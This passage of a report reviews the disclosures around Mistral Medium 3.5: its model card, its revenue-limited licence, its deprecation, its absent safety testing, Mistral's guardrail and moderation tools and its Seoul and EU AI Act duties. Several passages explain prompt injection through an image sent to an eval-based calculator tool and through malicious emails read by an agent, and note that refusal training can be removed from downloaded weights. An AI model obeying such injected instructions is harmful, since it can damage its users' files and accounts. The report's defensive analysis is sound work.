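# Mistral Medium 3.5: Its Model Card and What Mistral Disclosed About Safety

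## The model, its documents and its licence

Mistral AI is a French company based in Paris. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Mistral AI*. It builds large language models, sells access to them and lets the public download many of them. Mistral Medium 3.5, released at the end of April 2026, takes in text and images and produces text. It has 128 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model does. It can take in about 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, a limit called its context window. Users can turn step-by-step reasoning on or off for each request. Mistral calls it a "merged" model because one set of parameters now does work that the company used to split among several models. It replaced Medium 3.1 and the reasoning model Magistral in Le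 Chat, Mistral's chat assistant, and Devstral 2 in the coding tool Vibe.

The model is also "dense", meaning that it uses every parameter to produce every token. The Decoder's article *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* calls this a conservative choice, since competitors such as DeepSeek and Qwen have moved towards designs that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Mistral has built such models too, including Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token. Medium 3.5 is only slightly larger in total but uses about twenty times as many parameters per token, which makes it expensive to run, though simpler to deploy.

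Mistral published a model card for Medium 3.5. A model card is a short document that describes a model, how to use it and, in some cases, its limits and risks. A system card is a longer report, often over a hundred pages, in which a developer describes its safety tests and its reasons for releasing the model. None of the four Mistral documents described below is a system card.

Medium 3.5 has open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them within the limits of the licence. Mistral's repository holds the weights in two formats of about 134 gigabytes each, or roughly one byte per parameter. Mistral advertises that the model runs on "as few as four GPUs", which is plausible for data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, although the sample command in its model card uses eight. One user on the Hugging Face discussion page for *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B* posted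 instructions for running it on two workstation cards. The hardware is expensive, but a small firm or a determined hobbyist can get it, and Mistral cannot see what they do with the model.

Mistral built the model largely to serve as an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a mailbox. An agent can therefore make mistakes beyond a chatbot's bad text, such as sending the wrong email or changing the wrong file.

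### The four documents

The model card is the longest of them. It is hosted on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and opens with a short description and a list of features: image input, tool calling, support for dozens of languages, and close adherence to system prompts (standing instructions an operator places before a user's messages). Mistral then advises turning reasoning on for complex prompts and agentic work, with a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. With reasoning off, Mistral suggests a temperature from 0 to 0.7, with lower values for more focused answers.

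The card then gives two benchmark scores and some charts, followed by installation commands and sample code for software packages such as vLLM, SGLang and Transformers, which by a rough count make up three-quarters of the card. In the samples, the model writes a sentence whose words start with successive letters of the alphabet, uses a calculator tool to solve equations from an image, and advises on a move in a video-game battle. The card reports no safety results, and the word "safety" appears only once, as a setting in a sample configuration file.

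The documentation page fits on one screen. Mistral (2026) describes the model in one sentence, as "optimized for agentic and coding use cases", and gives the size of the context window, a line on the licence and a list of nine features of its programming interface, or API. The page has also carried a deprecation notice since the autumn.

Most of Mistral's launch post is about coding agents that run in the cloud and about Work mode, a new agent in Le Chat. The model itself gets one section of four short paragraphs with charts. The post lists the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens.

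The fourth document is a table on the company's legal site, which lists Medium 3.5 in the third row under the heading "Mistral Medium 3.0". The columns cover release, retirement and status, and one classifies the model as a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's category for models that can do many tasks. In May 2026 the entry had no documentation to download, though Mistral's entry for an earlier model, Large 3, links to a zip file of documentation.

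None of the four documents describes the training data. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, wrote its own card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* (2026). The card's fields for the size, collection and labelling of the training data are all marked "Undisclosed".

### Intended uses and benchmark scores

Mistral is fairly specific about the model's intended uses, mostly in the launch post. It built the model "for long-horizon tasks", for calling several tools reliably and for producing structured output that other software can read. It recommends the coding agents for well-defined work that takes up a developer's time "without taking their judgment": restructuring modules, writing tests, upgrading dependencies, investigating failed builds and fixing bugs. For office work, it suggests catching up on email, messages and calendar in one run, preparing for meetings, researching a topic across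 the web and internal documents, and triaging an inbox and drafting replies. NVIDIA's broader list also includes advanced chat and image understanding.

Neither Mistral nor NVIDIA names a use for which the model is unsuitable. The only restrictions on use in Mistral's card are the revenue exception in the licence and one sentence about third-party rights. NVIDIA comes closer to a caution, with a general notice that developers who build foundation models into their systems need to test them further on data from their own use case.

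Both headline scores are Mistral's own measurements. Mistral reports 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects for which a model has to write fixes that pass the project's tests, and 91.4% on τ³-Telecom, which simulates customer service at a phone company. In the launch post, Mistral ranks its SWE-bench Verified score above those of Devstral 2 and Qwen3.5 397B A17B, a larger Chinese model.

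These are also the favourable results. One of Mistral's charts compares Medium 3.5 with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and three Chinese models on six agentic benchmarks. The Decoder reads the chart as showing that Medium 3.5 leads on coding and telecom tasks but "trails Claude badly in banking ...". Mistral claims "best-in-class agentic capabilities" in the card's text, but the chart is a better guide for anyone who wants an agent for financial customer service.

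OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, announced on 23 February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Mistral led with Medium 3.5's score on it two months later. OpenAI's audit found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit examined problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. The 77.6% score is still some evidence that Medium 3.5 can fix bugs, but it is poor evidence for ranking the model against those from other developers, which may have seen more or fewer of the answers.

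### What the licence allows

Mistral releases the weights under what it calls a Modified MIT License. The ordinary MIT licence is among the most permissive in software. It lets people do anything with the software as long as they keep the notice, and it gives no warranty. Mistral had already used the modified version for Devstral 2 in December 2025, and Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) is the text from that release. The terms set out here are from that text. Medium 3.5 probably has identical terms, but this is not certain. The LICENSE file in its repository is 1.7 kilobytes, about the length of the Devstral 2 text, and a third-party directory, LLM Reference's *Mistral Medium 3.5*, gives the same revenue limit for the newer model. A company near the limit should go by the file in the Medium 3.5 repository.

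Under the licence, anyone who obtains the weights and the accompanying documentation may use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell them free of charge, on two conditions.

The first condition is the usual one: every copy, or substantial portion, must include the attribution to Mistral and the permission notice.

The second condition, which is the modification, bars anyone from exercising "any rights under this license" if the global consolidated monthly revenue of their company, or of their employer, exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. "Consolidated" means the whole corporate group counts, so a small subsidiary of a large firm is excluded. "Any rights" covers more than commercial use, so on a literal reading the clause would stop a safety team at a large technology company from downloading the weights to test them, unless Mistral agreed.

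The licence does not allow a company to use the model if its revenue in the previous month exceeded $20 million, which is equivalent to $240 million a year for a business with steady revenue. Because only the previous month counts, the rule can have odd results for seasonal businesses. A toy retailer with revenue of $180 million a year, $30 million of it in December, would lose its rights in January and regain them in February if January's revenue was back under the limit.

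The bar also covers "any derivatives, modifications, or combined works", whether they come from Mistral or a third party. (The licence calls this the restriction "in (b)", but its conditions are numbered 1 and 2, apparently through an editing error.) By late August 2026 the Hugging Face page for Medium 3.5 listed 13 fine-tuned versions, which other developers had trained further, and 34 quantised ones, which they had compressed to run on less memory. If the terms match, a large company cannot get round the limit by using one of these versions.

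Companies above the licence's threshold can ask Mistral's sales team for a commercial licence, which Mistral grants "at its sole discretion", or use the model on Mistral's own hosted services. The licence ends with the standard disclaimer that Mistral supplies the model "as is", gives no warranty and accepts no liability for claims or damages arising from its use.

The licence does not forbid any harmful use. It has no list of prohibited purposes and no clause on weapons, surveillance or malware, and it does not require those who pass the model on to keep safeguards in place. It does restrict use by revenue, so a large hospital group would fail its conditions even though a criminal with modest revenue would meet them.

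Under the heading "License", Mistral's card for Medium 3.5 adds a sentence saying that users must not use the model in a way that infringes, misappropriates or otherwise violates a third party's rights, including intellectual property rights. Read broadly, that could cover some harms, since breaking into someone's computer or defaming them violates their rights, but the law already prohibits those things. It is also unclear how far the sentence binds anyone, because it appears in the card, and the Devstral 2 text makes its permission subject only to its own two conditions.

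### Whether it is open source

In the model card, Mistral calls its terms an "open-source license" with exceptions for companies with large revenue. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, would not accept that description. Its definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, or restricting use in a particular field, including business. A licence that withholds every right from companies above a certain revenue fails the first requirement on a plain reading.

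"Open source" has a settled meaning in software, which rules out the exception in Mistral's licence. In Mistral's defence, the great majority of the world's companies fall under the limit, and Mistral states the exception in the same sentence as its "open source" claim. The wiki article from systems-analysis.ru uses "open-weight" for Mistral's models as a whole, and Mistral itself writes "open weights" in the launch post and on the documentation page. Hugging Face labels the licence "other".

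Mistral used the term "open source" loosely before this model. Its *Model weights* documentation page, which predates Medium 3.5, says "we open-source" above a list that includes models under research-only and non-production licences. In 2026, some users objected more to the change of terms than to the word. The Decoder describes the licence as a break from Large 3 and Small 4, which Mistral had released under Apache 2.0, a licence with no revenue limit. Within a day or so of the release, a user had opened a Hugging Face thread titled "This modified MIT stinks." Devstral 2 had set the precedent five months earlier. The label also matters legally, because the EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from some duties.

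### Release and deprecation

Mistral gives more than one release date. Its documentation page and Mistral's *Changelog* (2026) give 28 April 2026, while its legal site gives 29 April, as does NVIDIA for the upload to Hugging Face. The launch post is dated 22 May, and LLM Reference dates the release of the weights to about then. That date for the weights cannot be right, because users were discussing the model on Hugging Face three days before Mistral's staff posted a notice there on 1 May.

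Medium 3.5 remained Mistral's recommended model for six months. On 6 October, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. It released the weights on 29 October, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral deprecated Medium 3.5 on 31 October and now tells developers to use Large 4 for new integrations.

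Under Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model stays available through the API until a separate retirement date, after which requests to it fail with an error. Mistral's page for the older Medium 3 uses similar wording, "deprecated since May 22, 2026". The documentation page for Medium 3.5 still showed no retirement date on 20 November.

How long developers have depends on whether Medium 3.5 is still in public preview, which Mistral has not made clear. In its policy, Mistral promises one month's notice for models in public preview and six months for those in general availability, the stage at which it considers a model stable. Counting from 31 October, the notice period would last until the end of November 2026 for a preview model and the end of April 2027 for a generally available one. Mistral described Medium 3.5 as a public preview in the launch post. The model may have left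 that stage since, perhaps on 22 May, when Mistral deprecated Medium 3 in its favour, but the changelog doesn't record this. Mistral also doesn't always keep to its own notice periods. The changelog entry announcing the deprecation of OCR 4.0, a document-reading model, is dated 29 September and sets its retirement for the next day. Anyone who relies on the hosted version would be safer planning for the shorter period.

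The Devstral 2 licence has no expiry date and no clause that lets Mistral recall the model, so on the same terms a company under the revenue limit can keep running downloaded weights of Medium 3.5 for as long as it likes, though it has to maintain its own copy. Soon after the release, Mistral corrected an error in a configuration file that had degraded the model's performance on long inputs, and copies made before the correction keep the fault until their owners replace the file. These users cannot easily move to Large 4, which has nearly eight times as many weights and will not fit on the four GPUs that made Medium 3.5 attractive. Companies over the revenue limit lose more when the API version retires, because without hosted access they can lawfully use the model only under a commercial licence from Mistral.

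## Guardrails and safety testing

In late August 2026, four months after the release of Medium 3.5, the model's Hugging Face card still had no section on risks or limitations. It included no safety evaluations, which test whether a model can cause or assist harm, and no advice on guardrails, the safeguards that developers place around a model, such as a safety instruction or a filter on inputs and outputs. The repository had no separate safety document either. In May, it contained only the weights, some configuration files, a folder of images, the licence, the card and a system prompt.

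Mistral may have tested the model without publishing the results, so their absence from the card is not evidence that Mistral did no testing. Unpublished results don't help a developer decide whether to use the model.

The system prompt is the closest thing in the repository to a guardrail, but it seems to serve other purposes. The file is 1.46 kilobytes, or roughly 250 words. According to SGLang's guide to Mistral Medium 3.5, the default prompt contains the model's identity, the current date and guidelines for using tools. The model's chat template, a file that arranges messages into the format the model requires, adds this prompt whenever a developer supplies no system message. The prompt is therefore on by default even for someone running the weights at home, but any other system message replaces it.

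### Details that are easy to misread

Hugging Face labels most of the files in the repository "Safe". The label comes from a scan for malicious code, which does not test what the model writes.

The card's one use of the word "safety" could mislead in a similar way. It appears in Mistral's instructions for connecting Vibe to a copy of the model on the user's own server, in a block of settings that the user pastes into a configuration file. One line reads `safety = "neutral"`. The card doesn't define this setting, but it is most likely a label for a Vibe mode, because it sits directly under the mode's display name and description. Someone searching the card for safety information could mistake it for a rating, but it can't be a test result because users enter it themselves before Vibe has contacted the model.

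The calculator sample is more serious. Mistral's code gives the model a tool called `my_calculator` and an image of equations from a maths-tutoring website. The model reads the image, writes an expression such as `3 * (4 + 5)` and sends it to the tool, which passes the text to Python's `eval` function and returns the answer. But `eval` will run any Python expression, including one that deletes files or reads passwords, with the permissions of whoever started the script. The model would normally send only arithmetic, but the image comes from outside and can contain text instructions that the model then follows. Planting instructions in material that a model will read is called prompt injection.

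Mistral gives no warning about this. Short demonstrations like this one often take the same shortcut, but developers copy code from model cards, and Mistral promotes this model for its ability to call tools. A parser that accepts only numbers and arithmetic operators would have taken a few more lines.

### The safety prompt and the moderation service

Mistral gives guardrail advice in its general documentation, which covers its models as a group. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* describes the simplest option, a four-sentence system prompt. It begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content. The prompt is off by default. When a developer sets `safe_prompt` to true in a Mistral API request, Mistral adds the prompt before the conversation.

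Mistral reports that, with this safety prompt, its models declined every question in a set of adversarial prompts supplied by the community. It doesn't give the number of prompts or the refusal rate without the safety prompt, so readers can't tell how much difference the safety prompt made. The page's worked example comes from Mistral 7B and Mistral Large, both much older than Medium 3.5. Both models answered "How to kill a linux process", a harmless request for help with stopping a program, so the example is a small check against excessive refusals.

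Mistral has deprecated the `safe_prompt` setting, but the prompt's text is public, and anyone running a downloaded model can add it to the system message or remove it. The prompt may well have some effect on Medium 3.5, which Mistral advertises as following system prompts closely.

On the same page, Mistral suggests using a model to moderate its own prompts and answers by sorting them into categories such as physical harm, economic harm and fraud. This also works with downloaded weights. Mistral says its models do this accurately but gives no figures. Checking a message with a second pass through a model as large as Medium 3.5 also takes a lot of compute.

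Mistral now recommends Custom Guardrails. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains that they rely on a moderation service, a separate classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 in each of 11 categories. Seven cover sexual content, hate, violence, dangerous behaviour, crime, self-harm and personal information. Three cover tailored medical, financial and legal advice, and the last covers jailbreaking (attempts to manipulate a model into ignoring its safety rules). A score above a category's threshold counts as a violation. Mistral chose the default thresholds using an internal test set, and developers can change them.

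Mistral's server blocks messages based on classifier scores only if the developer adds a guardrail to the request or to an agent. A guardrail added to an agent applies to every conversation with that agent, unless a later request overrides it. If the developer sets the self-harm threshold at 0.1, for example, and the classifier gives a user's message a score of 0.3, the server returns an error and the message never reaches the model. A message that scores 0.05 goes through.

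Custom Guardrails have some important gaps for a model like Medium 3.5:

- They check only the input. A developer who also wants to check the model's answers has to call the moderation service separately and write the code that acts on the scores.
- The classifier reads text, while Medium 3.5 also accepts images.
- The categories describe kinds of content, so none of them would catch an agent's mistaken actions.
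- Mistral doesn't specify whether the check covers text that an agent's tools bring back from a web page or a mailbox, which is an obvious place for a prompt injection.

Mistral's guardrail examples use Mistral Small and never mention Medium 3.5. But guardrails attach to chat completions, conversations and agents, all of which Mistral lists as features of Medium 3.5, so they very probably work with it. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, found two moderation endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) on the July version of the model's documentation page. Its *Moderation and Content Filtering Endpoints* treats them as part of Medium 3.5, but they lead to Mistral's separate moderation classifier, and Mistral's November list of features doesn't include them.

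There is little published evidence of how well the classifier works. Mistral launched the first version, with nine categories, in November 2024. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) charts that version's performance by category on an internal test set. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier catches more violations with fewer false alarms. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data is private, and Mistral has since replaced that version. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) advertises the current version, from March 2026, as strong on complex multilingual conversations, but Mistral's guide to using it has no accuracy figures.

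The moderation service is free, so someone running Medium 3.5 at home could send it each message to check. Doing so would share every conversation with Mistral, and many people run models at home to avoid that. Custom Guardrails are unavailable to home users because Mistral's own servers enforce them.

### Shieldstral

In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a content moderation classifier that users can run themselves. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, released under the Apache 2.0 licence, that fits on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Mistral offers no hosted version, according to Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, so even customers of its API have to run the model on their own or rented hardware.

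Shieldstral has no fixed list of categories. The developer writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and supplies the text or image to judge along with a note on context and strictness. Shieldstral then calculates a raw score for each of the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, and a formula turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

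When the question describes a violation, Shieldstral flags content that scores above the default threshold of 0.5. In Mistral's examples, asking about exercises for core strength scores 0.003, and asking about hurting someone without being caught scores 0.986. A request for a scary story about monsters that eat people, judged for a children's learning platform, scores 0.531, so Shieldstral flags it at the default threshold but not at a threshold of 0.7.

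*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) attributes the model's performance largely to its training data. Publicly available safety datasets have inconsistent categories and labels, so the team converted them all into the same question-and-answer form. They also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each new version broke one policy but not a very similar one. These examples were meant to teach Shieldstral to apply a policy's exact wording, even when the policy was not in its training data.

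Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the classifier's model card, reports the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are violations with the share of violations the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 100. The table compares Shieldstral with two larger classifiers, one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba's Qwen team.

| Task and benchmark | Shieldstral (3B) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
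|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| Refusals, WildGuardTest | 90.3 | 93.9 | 90.1 |
| Multilingual prompts, PolyGuard | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| Multilingual prompts, RTP-LX | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |

Mistral's claim that Shieldstral "matches or outperforms" models up to seven times its size is about half right. Shieldstral comes close to the 20-billion-parameter model on most text benchmarks, but beats it on only 7 of the 18 in the card. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* puts the figure at three times its size for text, probably referring to the comparison with Qwen3Guard. Shieldstral does better on images, where it has the top score on two of three benchmarks. Mistral measured all of these scores itself.

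Mistral is much more open about Shieldstral's weaknesses than about those of Medium 3.5. In the small classifier's card, Mistral lists limitations including uneven reliability across languages and subjects, errors in the training labels, and trouble with disguised text and very long documents. Mistral trained Shieldstral on inputs of up to about 32,000 tokens and advises staying within that range, but in the sample Vibe settings for Medium 3.5, a session can grow to 168,000 tokens before the tool condenses it. A developer using Shieldstral to check a long session would have to split it into pieces and could miss a problem that spans several of them.

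None of Shieldstral's scores measures how Medium 3.5 behaves, and in late August the Medium 3.5 card had no mention of Shieldstral. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that on 5 August Mistral added Shieldstral to a list of related models on the documentation page and changed nothing else there.

### Safeguards in Vibe and Le Chat

Mistral says more about safeguards in its own products. In the launch post, it describes cloud coding agents that each run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can install software and make sweeping edits without touching the developer's own machine. Developers can watch the agent's file changes, tool calls and questions as it works. When it finishes, the agent can open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a person reviews before accepting.

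A sandbox protects the developer's laptop, but it gives less protection to the services Vibe connects to, which include GitHub, Jira and Slack. An agent with permission to post in Slack can still post the wrong thing from inside a sandbox. A developer can also move a session from the laptop to the cloud, and any approvals already given move with it, so permissions that seemed reasonable while the developer was watching still apply when the agent runs unattended.

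In Le Chat's Work mode, connectors are on by default, which gives the agent access to documents, mailboxes, calendars and other systems without the user choosing each one. Mistral says this is because the agent needs the context to act correctly. Users can see each tool call and the model's stated reasoning, and Le Chat asks for approval before sensitive steps such as sending a message, writing a document or modifying data. Which steps need approval depends on the user's permissions.

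Approval before sending is probably the most valuable of these protections, since it lets a person stop a mistaken or manipulated agent before it affects the outside world. But Mistral's examples of sensitive steps all involve writing or changing something. If reading needs no approval, the agent can open a malicious email before the user can intervene, and the protection then depends on the user noticing that a later request looks wrong. People who approve dozens of routine steps a day get careless. Mistral gives no figures on how often the agent attempts a harmful step or how often users catch one.

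These protections are part of Mistral's products, so they don't come with the weights. Someone who follows the card's instructions for running Vibe with a local copy of the model gets a coding agent that can run shell commands, but without Mistral's cloud sandbox. The local tool has its own approvals. In the card, Mistral doesn't advise users to set up their own sandbox.

### Who is responsible for safety

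Mistral generally holds that much safety work belongs in the application around a model. When it launched the moderation service in 2024, it wrote that "system level guardrails are critical to protecting downstream deployments" and invited users to adapt the tool to their own safety standards. In the Shieldstral announcement, it added that whether content is acceptable "depends on the product, the audience, and the moment", and that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

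This is right for much of what moderation covers. A hospital may want a model to discuss drug doses, while the maker of a homework app may not, and only the people building the product know which they need. The argument is stronger for agents, because the damage an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions the builder gives it.

The case for leaving guardrails to builders is weaker for requests that almost no product should fulfil, such as help with making a biological weapon, where the audience hardly matters. It also depends on the builder wanting guardrails. A criminal who downloads the weights to write malware is the builder, and can leave out the safety prompt, the moderation service and Shieldstral. The only protection left is whatever tendency to refuse Mistral trained into the model, and with enough computing power the criminal can train that away too. This limits what Mistral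 could achieve by making the model refuse more, but there is no public figure for how often Medium 3.5 refuses now.

A company that wants to connect Medium 3.5 to its customer mailbox needs to know how often the model follows instructions hidden in an email, because that determines what the agent can safely do without approval. The model card gives no safety information, so each builder has to run the test or guess. Mistral could measure this once and publish the result. If safety is mostly the builder's job, builders need more safety information from Mistral.

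### Hosts and outside tests

The companies that host the model also pass responsibility to others. In its card for Mistral Medium 3.5, NVIDIA declares the model ready for commercial use, states that it neither owns nor developed the model, and refers readers to Mistral's card, which contains no safety information. NVIDIA (2026) attached the same notice to a compressed version that it released on 1 July. Compression alters a model's parameters and can alter its behaviour, so a careful developer would repeat any safety tests on the compressed version.

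In its catalogue, Microsoft recommends Mistral Medium 3.5 for agentic research tasks because it uses tools well. Custom Guardrails are a feature of Mistral's API, so they may not apply when customers use the model through Microsoft.

Mistral cites no outside safety test of Medium 3.5 in its card, launch post or documentation page, so it is unclear whether anyone has run one. A refusal rate measured in Le Chat could reflect Mistral's moderation as much as the model, and would probably overstate how often the model refuses without it. Results for older Mistral models are a poor substitute, particularly for attacks that use images, because Mistral trained Medium 3.5's image-processing component from scratch.

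## Mistral's promises at Seoul and duties in the EU

In May 2024, Mistral promised to publish a policy on severe risks from its most capable models. It was one of 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that some observers criticized the commitments for being voluntary.

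In AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level.

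Eight numbered paragraphs set out the details. Companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They agree to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose those thresholds, and give specific examples. They also agree to describe their mitigations and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can bring the risk back below the threshold. The later paragraphs cover staff and resources, public reporting and outside involvement.

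A company may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share those details with trusted bodies such as its home government. Mistral could therefore have given the French government material that the public hasn't seen, but this exception doesn't release it from its promise to publish a framework.

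### Whether Mistral published a framework

Mistral missed the Paris deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks developers' safety policies, counted twelve developers with published policies a month after the summit, and Mistral was not among them (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral as having no published policy, along with five other signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

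The latest firm evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report in which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies. It lists Mistral as having signed the Seoul commitments, but adds, "The safety framework is not published." The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline and five weeks after Mistral released Medium 3.5. Mistral may have published a framework since then, perhaps around the release of Large 4 in October. It may also have an unpublished internal policy.

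The comparison of safety frameworks in the institute's grading sheets has a column for Mistral. The column contains the Seoul text, with a note that the company has no framework of its own, so someone skimming the table could mistakenly think it has one.

The panel gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks and the lowest overall score of the nine companies. These grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, so any good practices it kept private would have earned little credit. That caveat doesn't apply to the missing safety framework, because Mistral had promised to publish one.

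Cohere, G42 and Naver also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and all three are on METR's list of companies with published frameworks, so Mistral can't easily use its size or its distance from the largest American developers as an excuse.

### Medium 3.5 against the Seoul text

There is no framework to check Medium 3.5 against, so the Seoul text is the only standard available. The table compares the text's paragraphs, and part of its separate list of best practices, with what Mistral published about the model and the guardrails around it.

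| Seoul commitment | What Mistral published |
|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment | No risk assessment |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | No thresholds |
| III. Explain how mitigations keep risks below them | General advice on moderating content, with no link to severe risks |
| IV. Set out what happens if a model reaches a threshold | No process |
| V. Keep improving risk assessment and mitigation | Shieldstral |
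| VI. Assign roles and resources | No named roles |
| VII. Report publicly on all of this | No report |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders take part | No explanation |
| Best practice: report capabilities and appropriate uses | Benchmark scores, charts and a fairly specific list of uses |
| Best practice: report limitations and inappropriate uses | No stated limitations or unsuitable uses |

Most of the gaps in the right-hand column would be excusable if a framework existed. The commitments don't require a company to repeat its thresholds and governance in every model card, and a short card could link to them. The last two rows are different because a model card is the obvious place to describe a model's limitations and unsuitable uses. Mistral's card leaves these out and gives only the model's capabilities and suitable uses, which help to sell it.

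Paragraph IV matters more for Medium 3.5 than it would for a model that Mistral only hosted. Mistral could switch off a hosted model if it discovered a severe risk, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so its last real chance to apply a threshold was before it uploaded them at the end of April.

### Whether the commitments cover Medium 3.5

Mistral can reasonably argue that its Seoul commitments don't cover Medium 3.5. They apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Medium 3.5 probably falls short of that. On banking tasks it trails even Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system was finding thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers in the first half of 2026. Mistral claims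 no such ability in its launch material for Medium 3.5.

The definition doesn't specify a date for "the most advanced models". If it meant the best models of May 2024, Medium 3.5 would almost certainly qualify, given how much coding agents have improved since then. The more natural reading is that the standard rises as the field advances. A company that stays a year behind the leaders would then never have a frontier model, even if its newest release could do more harm than any model that existed when it signed.

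Mistral can fairly claim that the Seoul text didn't require a risk assessment of Medium 3.5, but this is a weaker excuse for the missing framework. Mistral signed as a developer of frontier AI and accepted a fixed date, and the text doesn't exempt signatories that fall behind their competitors. A company also needs thresholds and some testing before it can know that a model is safely below them.

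### The EU's two levels of duty

The EU AI Act is binding law and applies whether or not a model matches the best in the world. Article 53 sets basic duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models "with systemic risk" to test for severe risks and reduce them.

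The Act identifies models that pose systemic risk mostly by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion additions and multiplications). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that this threshold may change.

According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification by submitting evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that it has them but poses no systemic risk. Mistral could make the first argument for Medium 3.5 with much the same evidence it could use to show that the model falls outside the Seoul definition.

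### How much computing power Medium 3.5 took

A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

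Medium 3.5 is dense, so it uses all 128 billion parameters for every token. Training on each token takes 6 × 128 billion, or 768 billion, operations, so the model would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after about 13 trillion tokens. Small 4 uses only 6 billion parameters per token and would need about 280 trillion tokens. The dense design of Medium 3.5 puts it much closer to the heavier set of duties than a sparse model of similar size would be.

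Mistral's documents on Medium 3.5 give no token count or compute figure for its training. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which scores companies on what they disclose, gave the earlier Medium 3 zero for both training data size and training compute.

Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for a much smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3, offers a clue to how much compute Medium 3.5 took to train. In it, Mistral ticked the box for "More than 10 trillions tokens" of text. Training a model that small on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, far below the 10^25 threshold. The same amount of data would bring Medium 3.5 to 7.7 × 10^24, or 77% of the threshold, and 20 trillion tokens would bring it to 1.5 × 10^25, well over.

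It would be surprising if Mistral had trained its flagship on less text than one of its smallest models, so Medium 3.5 is probably near the threshold and may well be past it. The formula also leaves out some computation, such as processing images and generating synthetic training data, and the Act's recitals count synthetic data and fine-tuning towards the total. This estimate is still guesswork. Even if Mistral completed the same form for Medium 3.5 and ticked the same box, that wouldn't settle the classification, because the band begins below 13 trillion tokens and has no upper limit.

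Mistral's legal site classifies Medium 3.5 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. That could mean the company considers the model below the systemic-risk threshold, but the label would also be accurate for a model above it, since models with systemic risk are general-purpose models too. Medium 3.0, Medium 3.1 and both versions of Large 3 have the same label.

### What the Code of Practice adds

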